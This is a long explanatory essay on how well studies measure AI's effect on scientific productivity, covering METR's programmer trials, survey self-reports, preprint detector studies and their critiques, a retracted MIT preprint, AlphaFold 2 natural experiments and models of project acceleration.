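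A longer list of hypotheses can be useful if someone can tell which ones are promising. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a year then does better with a hundred to choose from than with twelve. If nobody can rank the ideas, the ninety that go untested add very little.

Automation would help to clear the queue, but it covers only some kinds of experiment. James Zou of Stanford University, who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that the experiments people can automate are still mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Codreanu said in an interview with Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the kinds of task AI may not yet do well still hold back discovery. Scientists save hours mostly on tasks that AI does well, so the hours saved are a poor measure of how much the other tasks limit discovery.

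### Developers who were slower and felt faster

All the figures for time saved depend on scientists knowing how long their work would have taken without AI. The best-known reason to doubt that they do is a software trial METR ran in early 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

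The slowdown result is now out of date, because the programmers used models that are nearly two years old. In METR's follow-up, which started in August 2025, programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals included a slowdown of up to 9%.

METR considered even those estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. The tasks AI helps with most were therefore the most likely to be missing. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 2025 trial is not good evidence that AI slows people down today.

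The gap between the programmers' estimates and their measured speed is still relevant. Right after doing the work, they thought they had been 1.25 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.80), but they had been 0.84 times as fast (1 ÷ 1.19). They overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

Dividing OpenAI's ratios by that factor of 1.5 gives a rough estimate of the speedup if the scientists made the same mistake. The overall speedup falls from 1.9 to about 1.3. Research software falls from 2.83 to 1.9, which is still a large gain. Research administration falls from 1.35 to 0.9, which would mean AI slowed scientists down on work they believed it sped up.

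With the same correction, the scientist with 7.8 hours of AI-assisted work would save about two hours a week instead of seven, enough for about 5% more output from a 45-hour week. This is an illustration, since results from 16 programmers in 2025 don't show the size of the error among biologists in 2026. But it suggests that the true saving is more likely to be positive than not, and that seven hours could be several times too high.

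### Which way the errors run

Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, commenting on OpenAI's study, said that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse. Even people who aren't enthusiasts can misjudge how much time AI saves, because they have to imagine how the week would have gone without it. They may picture doing a task the slow, tedious way rather than taking the shortcut they would really have taken. Work also feels shorter when it takes less effort, even if it takes just as long.

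A programmer often learns within minutes that the model's code doesn't run, but a biologist who follows bad advice about which pieces of DNA to join may not find out until a week later, as happened to many novices in the Active Site trial. Biologists may never include that lost week when estimating how much AI speeds up their work, which would make their estimates too high even if they timed their desk work perfectly.

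Scientists also do extra work because AI makes it easy, like the biologist who made forty charts when she needed five, and they may report the time saved on all of it. Limiting the question to "work of the same quality", as OpenAI does, doesn't remove this problem, because the extra work may be good and still not worth much.

Surveys can also understate the time AI saves. A biologist who talks to a model and then drops an experiment that would have failed has saved months, but may not think of that as time saved by AI. Scientists may also not notice help from AI built into other software. These omissions could be large, and scientists are unlikely to correct them when asked about hours saved per week.

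Forecasts deserve even less weight. In OpenAI's survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. When asked about an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, half said it would take four to seven years with AI, and another 22% said three years or less. Mathematicians chose the shortest period more often than engineers did (31% against 10%), which fits the fact that engineers do more physical work.

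The respondents' reasons are more informative than their numbers. Just over half of the reasons they gave were about finishing research tasks faster, while 23% were about finding more promising questions. Waiting for a fully booked microscope can cancel the time saved on faster tasks. If AI does bring discoveries forward by years in experimental biology, it seems more likely to do so by helping scientists find better questions, an effect no survey has measured.

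A model can estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, which avoids relying on users' memories. METR is doing this with Claude Code records that Anthropic shared, comparing Claude's estimates with the time people spent. Early results suggest that newer models save more time than older ones. Claude's estimates also correlated with completion times from an earlier study of programmers.

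Correlation alone does not establish how much time AI saves, though. If Claude estimated four hours for every two-hour job and eight for every four-hour job, its estimates would correlate perfectly with the true times but double every speedup. The method is safer for comparing one model with the next, because a constant error cancels out. Using it in biology would first require a set of laboratory and analysis tasks that people had timed without AI, since the known times METR used all come from software.

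## What publication records show

Surveys of time saved depend on scientists' memories, whereas published papers can be counted. Few papers mention whether AI was used, so researchers have to infer it. Some look for wording typical of language models, which can reveal biologists who draft with ChatGPT. Others look for machine learning among the methods, which can reveal those who train software to recognise cells. A biologist who uses AI for only one of these purposes shows up in only one kind of study. Both kinds then compare the output of people who seem to have adopted AI with that of people who don't.

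### Preprints before and after ChatGPT

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of wording. It covers 2.1 million preprints (papers that authors post online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. About 221,000 came from bioRxiv, a biology archive. The rest came from arXiv, which mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science, and from SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law.

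Kusumegi and colleagues built a detector by having OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and comparing the rewrites with the originals to find which words the model used more often. For each later abstract, they estimated how much of the text matched the model's word use, and flagged the abstract if that share passed a threshold. They counted an author as an "adopter" from the month of their first flagged abstract. They used difference-in-differences to compare adopters' monthly output with that of similar authors who had no flagged abstracts.

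Adopters' output rose by 52.9% on bioRxiv, 36.2% on arXiv and 59.8% on SSRN, relative to non-adopters. The gains varied with authors' likely first language, which the researchers guessed from names and institutions. On bioRxiv, output rose by 89.3% among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and 40.0% among authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries.

If AI makes it easier to write in a second language, that would explain the pattern. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) supports this explanation. After ChatGPT's release, the estimated share of AI-generated sentences rose by about 6.6 percentage points in papers from non-English-speaking countries and about 4.6 points in papers from English-speaking ones.

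The detector is applied only to abstracts, can't identify which co-author used AI, and misses text that authors have edited heavily. AI users it misses end up in the comparison group, which would normally make AI's effect look too small. But the way the study dates adoption biases the estimate upward.

### A rise that random flags also produce

An author can only become an adopter by posting a paper, and posting more papers gives the detector more chances to flag one. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this alone can create an apparent gain. If the detector flags each paper with probability *p*, the chance of at least one flag in a month with *n* papers is

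1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 30%, that chance is 30% for a month with one paper and 66% for a month with three.

The study measures the gain from the month just before an author's first flagged paper. That month has no flagged papers by definition, so it tends to have fewer papers overall. If an author's output varies randomly around a steady average (a Poisson distribution) and each paper has a chance *p* of being flagged, expected output in that month is 1 − *p* times the average. Later months return to the average. With *p* at 30%, output seems to rise by 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43), even though nothing about the author has changed.

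Renault and colleagues rebuilt the arXiv part of the study and repeated it with flags that had nothing to do with adopting AI.

| What triggered the flag | Apparent rise in output |
|---|---|
| The AI detector | 43% |
| The word "data", "paper" or "find" in the abstract | 45% |
| Chance | 35% |
| The AI detector, on papers from before ChatGPT | 12% |

Authors who "adopted" the word "data" seemed to gain about as much as those who adopted ChatGPT.

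Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, replied that the distortion is real but too small to explain the whole result. They assigned random flags at the same rate as the detector and found that output was still 13% to 20% higher after a detector flag than after a random one. They also identified adopters in 2023, compared their output in the first half of 2022 with the first half of 2024, and found a rise of 17% to 25%. The same test on data from before ChatGPT showed almost no change. A more cautious comparison, in which the control group included future adopters, showed a rise of about 7%.

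The reply makes a convincing case that some association remains, but one much smaller than the original headline figures. The reply gives no separate estimate for biology. The detector flagged 14.7% of papers at the lower threshold, which by the formula above would create a false rise of about 17%. If the detector flagged biology preprints at the same rate, correcting for this would reduce the bioRxiv figure from 53% to roughly 30%.

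The language gap may also shrink, because a group whose papers the detector flags more often shows a larger false rise. AI-assisted writing has grown fastest outside English-speaking countries.

None of these corrections accounts for who chooses to adopt AI. A biologist who wins a large grant may hire two students and start using ChatGPT in the same year, and would have posted more papers even without ChatGPT. Kusumegi and colleagues say that none of their estimates is causal. Adopters can be more productive even where randomly assigned access to AI adds no papers, as in Anthropic's study of social scientists.

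### Forty-one million papers

For *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on papers from AI journals and conferences to find research that used AI in its methods. They ran it on the titles and abstracts of 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025, and it identified 310,957 (0.75%) that used AI. About 18.4 million of the 41.3 million papers were at least partly about biology. Most of the common AI techniques, such as image-recognition networks, were older than large language models, so the study is only weak evidence about chatbots.

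Scientists with at least one AI paper published about three times as many papers a year as those with none. This figure has a similar problem to the preprint study, because scientists who publish more have more chances to write an AI paper. If AI papers were spread among authors at random, a scientist with five papers would have a 4% chance of having written one, and a scientist with fifty would have a 31% chance. Scientists with an AI paper would therefore look far more productive even if AI had no effect.

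A comparison in the study's supplement reduces this problem. Hao and colleagues matched 11,019 scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with scientists who had similar early records but never used it. In their tenth year, the AI users published 9.6% more papers. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI contributes to the advantage, but say they can't fully establish cause. The 9.6% figure may still be too high, because scientists who publish a lot are less likely to go the whole period without an AI paper, which leaves less productive people in the comparison group.

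The classifier agreed well with human experts on a test set, but AI papers are so rare that even a low error rate matters. If it wrongly flagged one in 500 non-AI papers, about 82,000 of the 310,957 papers it labeled as AI would be mistakes.

The study also found that AI narrows science. Hao and colleagues used a language model to place each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They repeatedly drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field, and measured how far each set spread from its centre. The spread of the AI papers was 4.6% smaller. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another. Scientists tended to use AI on topics with plentiful data, which may explain the clustering.

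This is decent evidence that AI papers cluster, but weaker evidence that AI has narrowed science as a whole, because the comparison is between AI papers and other papers, not between science before and after AI. A group that makes up less than 1% of papers can cluster without any topic being abandoned. AI papers may also appear more similar partly because they share terms such as "neural network".

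Other evidence suggests that AI can broaden research. Kusumegi and colleagues found that bioRxiv authors cited slightly newer and less-cited work after adopting language models. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 2 shifted basic research toward less-studied proteins.

### More papers from the same experiments

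Even if AI caused the extra biology preprints, most of them probably don't represent extra experiments. ChatGPT had been available for only about a year and a half when the data ended. The projects that Hebenstreit and colleagues asked about took six years on average. Many projects are shorter, but few go from hypothesis to preprint in 18 months, so most of the experiments behind the extra preprints must have begun before their authors adopted AI.

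AI could have helped authors finish analyses or write up results that had been waiting. Other scientists benefit from getting those results sooner, but part of that benefit happens only once. A laboratory with six unwritten studies can clear its backlog in a year, and after that its output again depends on how fast it can run experiments. Authors could also have spread the same results over more papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an analysis of four preprint archives in which authors submitted and revised papers faster after ChatGPT's release, particularly in computational fields. One would expect this pattern if AI helps more with text and code than with growing cells.

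Because AI has made writing easier, editors can also no longer treat sophisticated prose as a rough sign of care. Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of each abstract by the length of its words and sentences. Preprints with more complex writing were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no sign of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern.

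Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-written language often hides weak science. That may be right, but the detector catches careless users more easily than those who edit thoroughly, so the AI-assisted group probably contains too many careless authors. Many good preprints from 2023 and 2024 would also still have been under review when the study ended.

*GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) suggests that the extra papers are not mostly filler. It compared social and behavioural scientists whose papers showed signs of AI use with matched authors. By 2025 the AI users' output had risen by about 72% relative to the others, and the number of their papers in the top 5% of journals had risen by 81%. The study can't rule out that ambitious authors adopted AI sooner, but authors who produced only weaker papers would be unlikely to do so well in leading journals.

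Tim Requarth, a neuroscientist and journalist, calls publication counts "markers of production, not progress" in *AI won’t fix a broken system* (2026). Counts can still measure throughput if the typical paper contains about as much research as before, but AI may change that amount.

### When a researcher's time becomes worth more

*The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology in science* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how researchers divide their time between projects. The model borrows from a theory of how animals look for food, in which an animal should leave a berry bush once it could gather food faster by moving on, even if some berries remain.

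In the model, a project goes like this:

1. The researcher spends a time *s* on discovery, which includes forming a hypothesis, running experiments and looking at early data. She then learns *v*, the most the project could be worth.
2. She either abandons the project and starts another, or develops it into a paper.
3. Developing it begins with a time *a* of required work, such as making figures and formatting the manuscript.
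4. She can then spend a further time *b* on refinement, such as follow-up experiments and deeper analysis. Each extra week captures more of the project's value, but less than the week before.

She chooses which projects to develop, and how far, to get the highest long-run return on her time:

λ = average value captured per project ÷ average time per project

The return λ is also the cost of her time, because an hour spent on this paper is an hour taken from the next one. She stops refining when another hour would add less than λ. If *u* is the share of a project's value that she captures, developing it is worthwhile only when

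*v* × *u* > λ × (*a* + *b*)

Under this condition, she abandons projects whose value falls below a threshold. Saving time at any stage raises λ, but the effect on the papers depends on which stage AI speeds up.

If AI shortens discovery, a researcher can start again with less lost time, so she becomes pickier about what she publishes. She also refines each paper less because her time is worth more elsewhere. If AI shortens the work required to publish, she also refines less, but she publishes weaker projects. Her time has become more valuable, which counts against a marginal project, but Duede and colleagues prove that the time saved on publishing always outweighs this. If AI speeds up refinement, she develops each published project more thoroughly and may become either more or less selective about what she publishes.

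An invented example shows roughly how large the effects are. Each project's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Discovery takes four months and required work takes two. Every two months of refinement captures 63% of the remaining value. AI then makes one stage twice as fast.

| Stage that AI speeds up | Share of projects published | Value captured from a project worth 80 | Change in papers per year | Change in value per year |
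|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 88% | – | – |
| Discovery | 58% | 83% | +31% | +36% |
| Required work | 75% | 87% | +18% | +10% |
| Refinement | 74% | 93% | +18% | +21% |

Halving the required work and halving refinement time each produce 18% more papers, but halving refinement time adds about twice as much value. Someone who saw only the number of papers couldn't tell these cases apart. The amount of research in a paper depends on which work AI has sped up, so a paper is no longer a fixed unit of output.

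The model is theoretical, not a measurement. Duede and colleagues deliberately assume that AI makes no mistakes and costs almost nothing, and that time is the researcher's only scarce resource. The last assumption fits a theorist better than a biologist. A biologist who can't start another project because the microscope is fully booked has fewer other uses for her spare time, so she may well spend it improving her current paper.

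Where the model fits biology, the case of required work is probably the closest, since scientists use chatbots heavily for writing. Laboratories would then publish more papers, each a little less developed, including some from projects they would once have dropped. Some of those would still be useful, because a short report of a failed experiment can save another laboratory from repeating it.

### A large effect that nobody could check

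Counting discoveries instead of papers would avoid many of these problems. A preprint from November 2024 appeared to do that. In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, described a trial with 1,018 scientists at a large American company that develops new materials. The company had supposedly given teams an AI tool in three randomly assigned waves, starting in May 2022.

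According to the preprint, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and built 17% more product prototypes. The best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little. The study looked like the large randomised trial that the field lacked, one that followed working scientists' discoveries through to products.

The claims spread quickly. Futurism later recounted that The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic had covered them. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* adds that the European Central Bank and the US Congress's research service referred to the work, and that two leading MIT economists praised it.

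Those economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, later took their concerns about the research to MIT. In May 2025, after a confidential review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the preprint to be withdrawn. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) does not explain what the review found, citing student privacy laws. arXiv removed the preprint, citing concerns about the data and incomplete ethics-board requirements, according to The Atlantic's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025).

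The story had been odd from the start. In the newsletter The BS Detector, a materials scientist asked why a company would run such an elaborate trial on its own staff and then give the data anonymously to one first-year doctoral student. The scientist also doubted that any company would have over a thousand people working on discovering materials, since even large research laboratories assign only a small fraction of their scientists to that work.

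The preprint never named the company, so readers could not ask it whether the trial had taken place, and precise figures and a sophisticated analysis could not make up for that. The episode is not evidence that AI fails to help scientists discover materials, but the 44% figure is unreliable even as a rough guide. Acemoglu and Autor went public partly because they worried that it was already influencing projections of AI's effect on science.

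The preprint study was much easier to check. Kusumegi and colleagues did not release their paper-level data, but arXiv's records are public, so Renault and colleagues could rebuild the analysis and publish their criticism within five months. The AI companies' studies of usage records fall in between, because the companies are named but their data are private.

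## AlphaFold 2 as a natural experiment

Most AI tools spread gradually, and the scientists who adopt them first tend to differ from other scientists. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2021, is the main exception in biology. It gave every biologist the same predictions at once, but these added new information about some proteins and were largely redundant for others. Researchers can therefore compare these two groups of proteins instead of comparing scientists who adopted AI with those who didn't.

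### What arrived in July 2021

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape affects what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more.

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. It compares the protein with its relatives in other species to find pairs of positions that tend to change together, which suggests they lie close together in the folded protein. It also gives each part of a prediction a confidence score.

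Protein structure prediction programs have competed every two years since 1994. Hill and Stein report that up to 2016, winning teams' average scores rarely passed 40 out of 100. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018. AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in November 2020, about the level the judges treated as equal to an experimental result.

Biologists had some warning of the release, because the 2018 result showed rapid progress and the 2020 result came eight months before it. But few could have planned earlier projects around accurate predictions, and most had no access to them until Google DeepMind published the program and about 365,000 predicted structures. A year later, the database of predictions covered more than 200 million proteins. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026) describes the release as one of the best-defined AI shocks to any scientific field.

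### How difference-in-differences works

A simple comparison of research before and after July 2021 would credit AlphaFold 2 with the effects of everything else that changed, including better microscopes and the end of pandemic lockdowns. Difference-in-differences uses a second group to estimate what would have happened anyway. Here is an invented example:

| Proteins | Papers a year before | Papers a year after | Growth |
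|---|---|---|---|
| No known structure before AlphaFold 2 | 100 | 150 | 50% |
| Structure already known | 1,000 | 1,200 | 20% |

If the first group would also have grown by 20% without AlphaFold 2, it would have reached 120 papers. It reached 150, so the estimated effect is a 25% increase (150 ÷ 120 = 1.25).

The main assumption is that the two groups would have moved in parallel without AlphaFold 2. Researchers cannot test this directly because they cannot observe the years after 2021 without it, so they can only check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand.

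The result also depends on what "parallel" means. If both groups would have gained the same number of papers without AlphaFold 2, the first group should have gained 200, and AlphaFold 2 seems to have reduced its output by 150 papers. Hill and Stein instead assume equal percentage growth, which is more sensible when one group starts with ten times as many papers as the other.

With this method, a shift in attention can also look like an increase in research. Suppose AlphaFold 2 led scientists to write 25 papers about the first group that they would otherwise have written about the second. The totals would be 145 and 1,175 instead of 120 and 1,200. Difference-in-differences would show a 23% gain for the first group, although the combined total would still be 1,320 papers.

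### Scientists who build on AlphaFold 2

The broadest study is *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), which analysed 5 million papers, patents, clinical articles and protein structures. It compared researchers and laboratories whose citations suggest they built on AlphaFold 2 with others in structural biology, the field that studies the shapes of proteins. It made the same comparison for people who built on other prominent advances, some involving AI and some not. The Innovation Growth Lab did the study on commission, according to its project page, *Impacts of AI in Science*.

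Researchers and laboratories that built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a 45% to 49% higher rate. They published only slightly more papers overall, 2.5% more for researchers and 5.1% more for laboratories. Patents were 23% to 34% more likely to cite their work. Papers that built on AlphaFold 2 were about twice as likely as ordinary structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles, but no more likely to be about disease. Clinical citations did not increase significantly for the researchers or laboratories themselves.

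The other advances were associated with similar gains in papers and patent citations, so AlphaFold 2's gains on those measures may mostly reflect the kind of scientist who adopts new methods early. The gain in experimental structures is harder to explain by early adoption, because it was larger for AlphaFold 2 than for the other advances.

Even that estimate may be too high, for the same reason as in the preprint studies. A scientist who publishes more has more chances to cite AlphaFold 2, and one who has just solved a structure has a reason to cite it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records, but say they can't establish cause. Hill and Stein also cite a 2026 paper by Zhengyi Yu, which found that structural biologists who were already highly productive were more likely to adopt AlphaFold 2.

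### Proteins that gained a structure

Hill and Stein compared about 503,000 proteins that had no experimental structure before July 2021 with about 44,000 that had one. AlphaFold 2's confidence scores were about the same for both groups, but its predictions added much more information about the first. As the outcome, they counted papers about each protein from 2017 to 2024, excluding those that reported structures.

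Papers about previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to papers about solved ones, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers that covered several proteins. By 2024 the relative rise was 35% to 40%. The two groups had followed similar trends before AlphaFold 2's release.

Research on fertilisation in zebrafish shows how a prediction can lead to new work. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that a protein on the egg was essential but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold 2 predicted the structure of a little-known sperm protein, which led the team to propose that this protein joins two others to form the part of the sperm that the egg recognises. The team confirmed this with experiments.

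The 16% to 25% is a relative gain, and the study does not show that biologists wrote more papers in total. Hill and Stein's estimates imply that the yearly number of recorded papers fell after 2021 in both groups, by about 39% for solved proteins and 29% for unsolved ones, probably because the database's curators had not yet added many recent papers. This delay would not bias the estimated gain if it affected both groups equally, but the estimate would be too high if curators gave priority to little-known proteins.

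Citations provide some evidence that AlphaFold 2 caused the shift. By 2024, papers about unsolved proteins cited it about 50% more often than papers about solved ones, but only about 2% of all these papers cited it. If the relative rise by 2024 consisted entirely of extra papers, about a quarter of the papers on unsolved proteins would exist because of AlphaFold 2, and most of those would not have cited it. Scientists often fail to cite their tools, but the gap is large enough that something else may have contributed.

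Hill and Stein also looked for an effect on early drug research, using published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein. They estimated a relative rise of about 2%, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −22% to +34%). The interval is too wide to rule out an effect as large as the one on papers. The data also exclude the many tests that drug companies never publish.

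A small effect would still make sense, because a company needs to know that a protein matters in a disease before it looks for a drug to block it. *What Was AlphaFold?*, a critical blog from the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, part of a professors' association, describes a later draft of the paper that reports 5% to 10% more patents referring to previously unsolved proteins, and only since 2025. By comparison, discovering a link between a gene and a disease raises patent applications by more than 100% within four to five years.

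### More experiments on familiar proteins

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, counted the experimental structures that laboratories deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the field's public archive. Nearly all of their 530,495 proteins received a prediction, so they had no untreated group. Instead, they compared proteins by the share of the chain that AlphaFold 2 predicted with high confidence.

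They estimate that going from no confident prediction to a complete one raised total deposits by 41%. Among proteins that already had a structure, it raised deposits of further structures by 64%. But the average protein had confident predictions for 87% of its chain, so few proteins had coverage near zero. Comparing the quarter of proteins with the best coverage to the quarter with the worst gives more realistic figures of 14% for total deposits and 21% for further structures.

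The finding about further structures is the more convincing of the two. In the raw data, these deposits rose most for the best-predicted proteins, as the estimate would suggest. Total deposits, however, rose most for the worst-predicted proteins, and the estimated effect on total deposits becomes positive only after statistical adjustments. Mohnen and Gans reasonably suggest that better electron microscopes helped with large proteins and membrane proteins, which AlphaFold 2 predicts less well. But the 41% estimate is reliable only if they adjusted for this correctly.

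The share of unsolved proteins that received a first structure each year fell by an estimated 31%, from about two in a thousand, and part of that decline seems to have begun before AlphaFold 2. Of the first structures that laboratories did produce, a larger share were of proteins with close relatives whose structures were already known.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Hill and Stein found a shift toward less-studied proteins, while Mohnen and Gans found more work on familiar ones. The findings probably differ mainly because the studies measured different outcomes. Hill and Stein counted papers about what proteins do and left out structure papers, while Mohnen and Gans counted structures. A biologist with a good prediction can study a protein's function without first paying for an experimental structure, so functional research can spread to less-studied proteins even as fewer proteins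 get a first experimental structure.

Jerry Qian's *AI in the Lab* (2026) found that structural biologists moved away from proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts well, especially when few other scientists needed the structure. Hill and Stein describe this result without giving its size. They found hardly any such shift across the whole field, and attribute the difference to the comparison group, since Qian compared proteins within narrow classes. Qian's result fits the fall in first structures, but not the rise in further structures of well-predicted proteins. It would fit both if laboratories dropped experiments that would only confirm a predicted shape and did more experiments on how a protein changes shape or binds a drug.

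Two other studies found that AlphaFold 2 broadened research. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson linked it to more unusual structures, and *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (2026) concludes that it expanded the frontier of structural biology. By contrast, Mohnen and Gans found fewer structures with new kinds of folds. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson's result may differ because of their comparison group. Scientists who use AlphaFold 2 may study more unusual proteins than their colleagues do, even if a good prediction makes scientists less likely to run an experiment on any given unsolved protein.

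Gabriel Cavalli's study, in the 2024 version that Hill and Stein cite, covers academic laboratories that were already working on protein prediction when the first AlphaFold appeared in 2018. Those run by life scientists responded by hiring more computer scientists. This is evidence about how laboratories adapt to AI, but it doesn't show whether they produced more.

### Did predictions replace experiments?

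AlphaFold 2 has not replaced laboratory structure determination. Hill and Stein found that scientists deposited experimental structures at about the same rate after AlphaFold 2's release in July 2021 as before, or slightly faster. More than 60% of the structures deposited in early 2024, near the end of the data, came from measurements made after the release, so scientists were not just finishing old projects.

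This part of the study has no comparison group, so deposits might have grown faster or slowed down without AlphaFold 2. It also does not contradict the 41% found by Mohnen and Gans, who compared well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones. Their data run to 2025, and the effect on further structures became statistically clear only in 2023.

There is good evidence that predictions help with the experiments. In the most common method, scientists fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and calculate its shape from the way the rays scatter. The calculation is easier if they start from the known shape of a similar protein, but some proteins have no similar protein whose shape is known. After AlphaFold 2's release in July 2021, scientists began to use its predictions as the starting point. Among X-ray structures with a recorded starting point, by early 2024 they used the predictions for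 more than half of those without a similar known structure and about 10% of those with one. The increase is hard to attribute to anything else, because it began right after the release and the scientists recorded what they had used.

Scientists also have reasons to keep doing experiments. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, point out that the predictions leave out attached molecules, such as drugs, and the protein's surroundings. They estimated that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold 2 had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. In the survey quoted by the AAUP-NC blog, only 6% of structural biologists said they trusted predictions enough to skip experimental checks always or most of the time. Hill and Stein also suggest that experts may prefer to continue the work they trained for.

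Whether AlphaFold 2 raised throughput depends on what counts as a unit of research:

| Measure | Change after AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|
| Structures available, including predictions | About 1,500-fold increase |
| Experimental structures deposited per year | Little change |
| Share of structural biologists' time spent determining structures | From 47% to 40% |
| Papers on previously unsolved proteins, relative to solved ones | 16% to 25% more |
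| Drug-binding tests on those proteins, relative to solved ones | No clear change |

The first figure comes from Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026) and the third from the AAUP-NC blog. Together, the second and third suggest a gain that a count of structures would miss. If the same number of scientists produced the same number of structures in 40 hours instead of 47, they completed about 18% more structures per hour of that work (47 ÷ 40 = 1.175). They used the time saved for something else, which may have been more valuable.

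The structures themselves may also have changed. Mohnen and Gans found more structures that showed a protein in a new shape or attached to another molecule, which can teach biologists more than another picture of the same shape. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that the more unusual structures were also less sharp. A fair measure of throughput would therefore need to record the type and quality of each structure as well as the number.

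### Language models leave no comparison group

ChatGPT's release did not divide biologists into a group that gained new information and a group that already had it. Scientists started using language models at different times and for different tasks, often by choice, so comparing users with non-users has the same weakness here as in the publication studies. AlphaFold 2's users also chose when to start, but Hill and Stein could avoid the problem by comparing proteins rather than users.

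Language models also change too quickly for the available records to track. Half of the experimental structures in Hill and Stein's data took at least 11 months from measurement to deposit, and publication typically took another five months. AlphaFold 2's published predictions remained useful throughout that time, but Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026. A structure published today may therefore reflect help from a language model that the researchers stopped using a year ago.

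The hardest problem is that language models affect almost everyone. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues use AI every day, and the rest may have co-authors who do. Researchers could compare fields where AI helps a lot with fields where it helps less, much as Mohnen and Gans compared proteins with better and worse predictions. But this would measure only the difference between the fields. If AI raised output by 30% in computational biology and 20% in field ecology, the comparison would show a gain of about 8% (1.3 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.08) and miss the 20% that both fields gained.

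Growth in computational biology might also have sped up even without AI, because reading DNA was getting cheaper. Giving randomly chosen laboratories access to a model at different times would allow a cleaner comparison, but only if they could not already get the model elsewhere.

Some of what researchers learned from AlphaFold 2 probably applies to language models. Scientists did not abandon a step when AlphaFold 2 made it easier, and the effects appeared sooner in research on what proteins do than in drug research. Hill told Kellogg Insight that drug discovery has so many bottlenecks that fully automating any single task would not meaningfully speed it up.

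The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to language models. AlphaFold 2 solved a well-defined problem, with about 170,000 experimental structures to learn from and a clear test of success, while scientists use language models for tasks as different as writing grant applications and computer code. The 16% to 25% figure also measures a change in which proteins biologists study, so it can't be used to estimate how much more research they complete with ChatGPT or Claude.

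## Models of the whole research process

Language models arrived without a comparison group like AlphaFold 2's, so some researchers calculate their effect from estimates of how much AI speeds up each kind of task and what share of a project each kind takes up. In two such models, today's AI could make laboratory science less than twice as fast. Much better AI would make it three or four times as fast in one model and ten times as fast in the other, mainly because only the second assumes that robots speed up the lab work too.

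### The arithmetic of a three-year project

Hebenstreit and colleagues sort a project's time into compressible time, which AI or robots can shorten, and non-compressible time. Their formula is

total time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration factor) + non-compressible time

They apply it to an invented project that lasts 36 months, about as long as a PhD. Cognitive work, which covers every step except the experiment itself, takes 24 months. Physical work takes 12 months, of which 3 are non-compressible. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of work, the project takes

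24 ÷ 2 + 9 ÷ 2 + 3 = 19.5 months

If future systems make cognitive work 100 times faster and physical work 25 times faster, it takes

24 ÷ 100 + 9 ÷ 25 + 3 = 3.6 months

| Project duration in months | Physical work unchanged | Physical work 2x faster | Physical work 25x faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work unchanged | 36 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Cognitive work 2x faster | 24 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Cognitive work 100x faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

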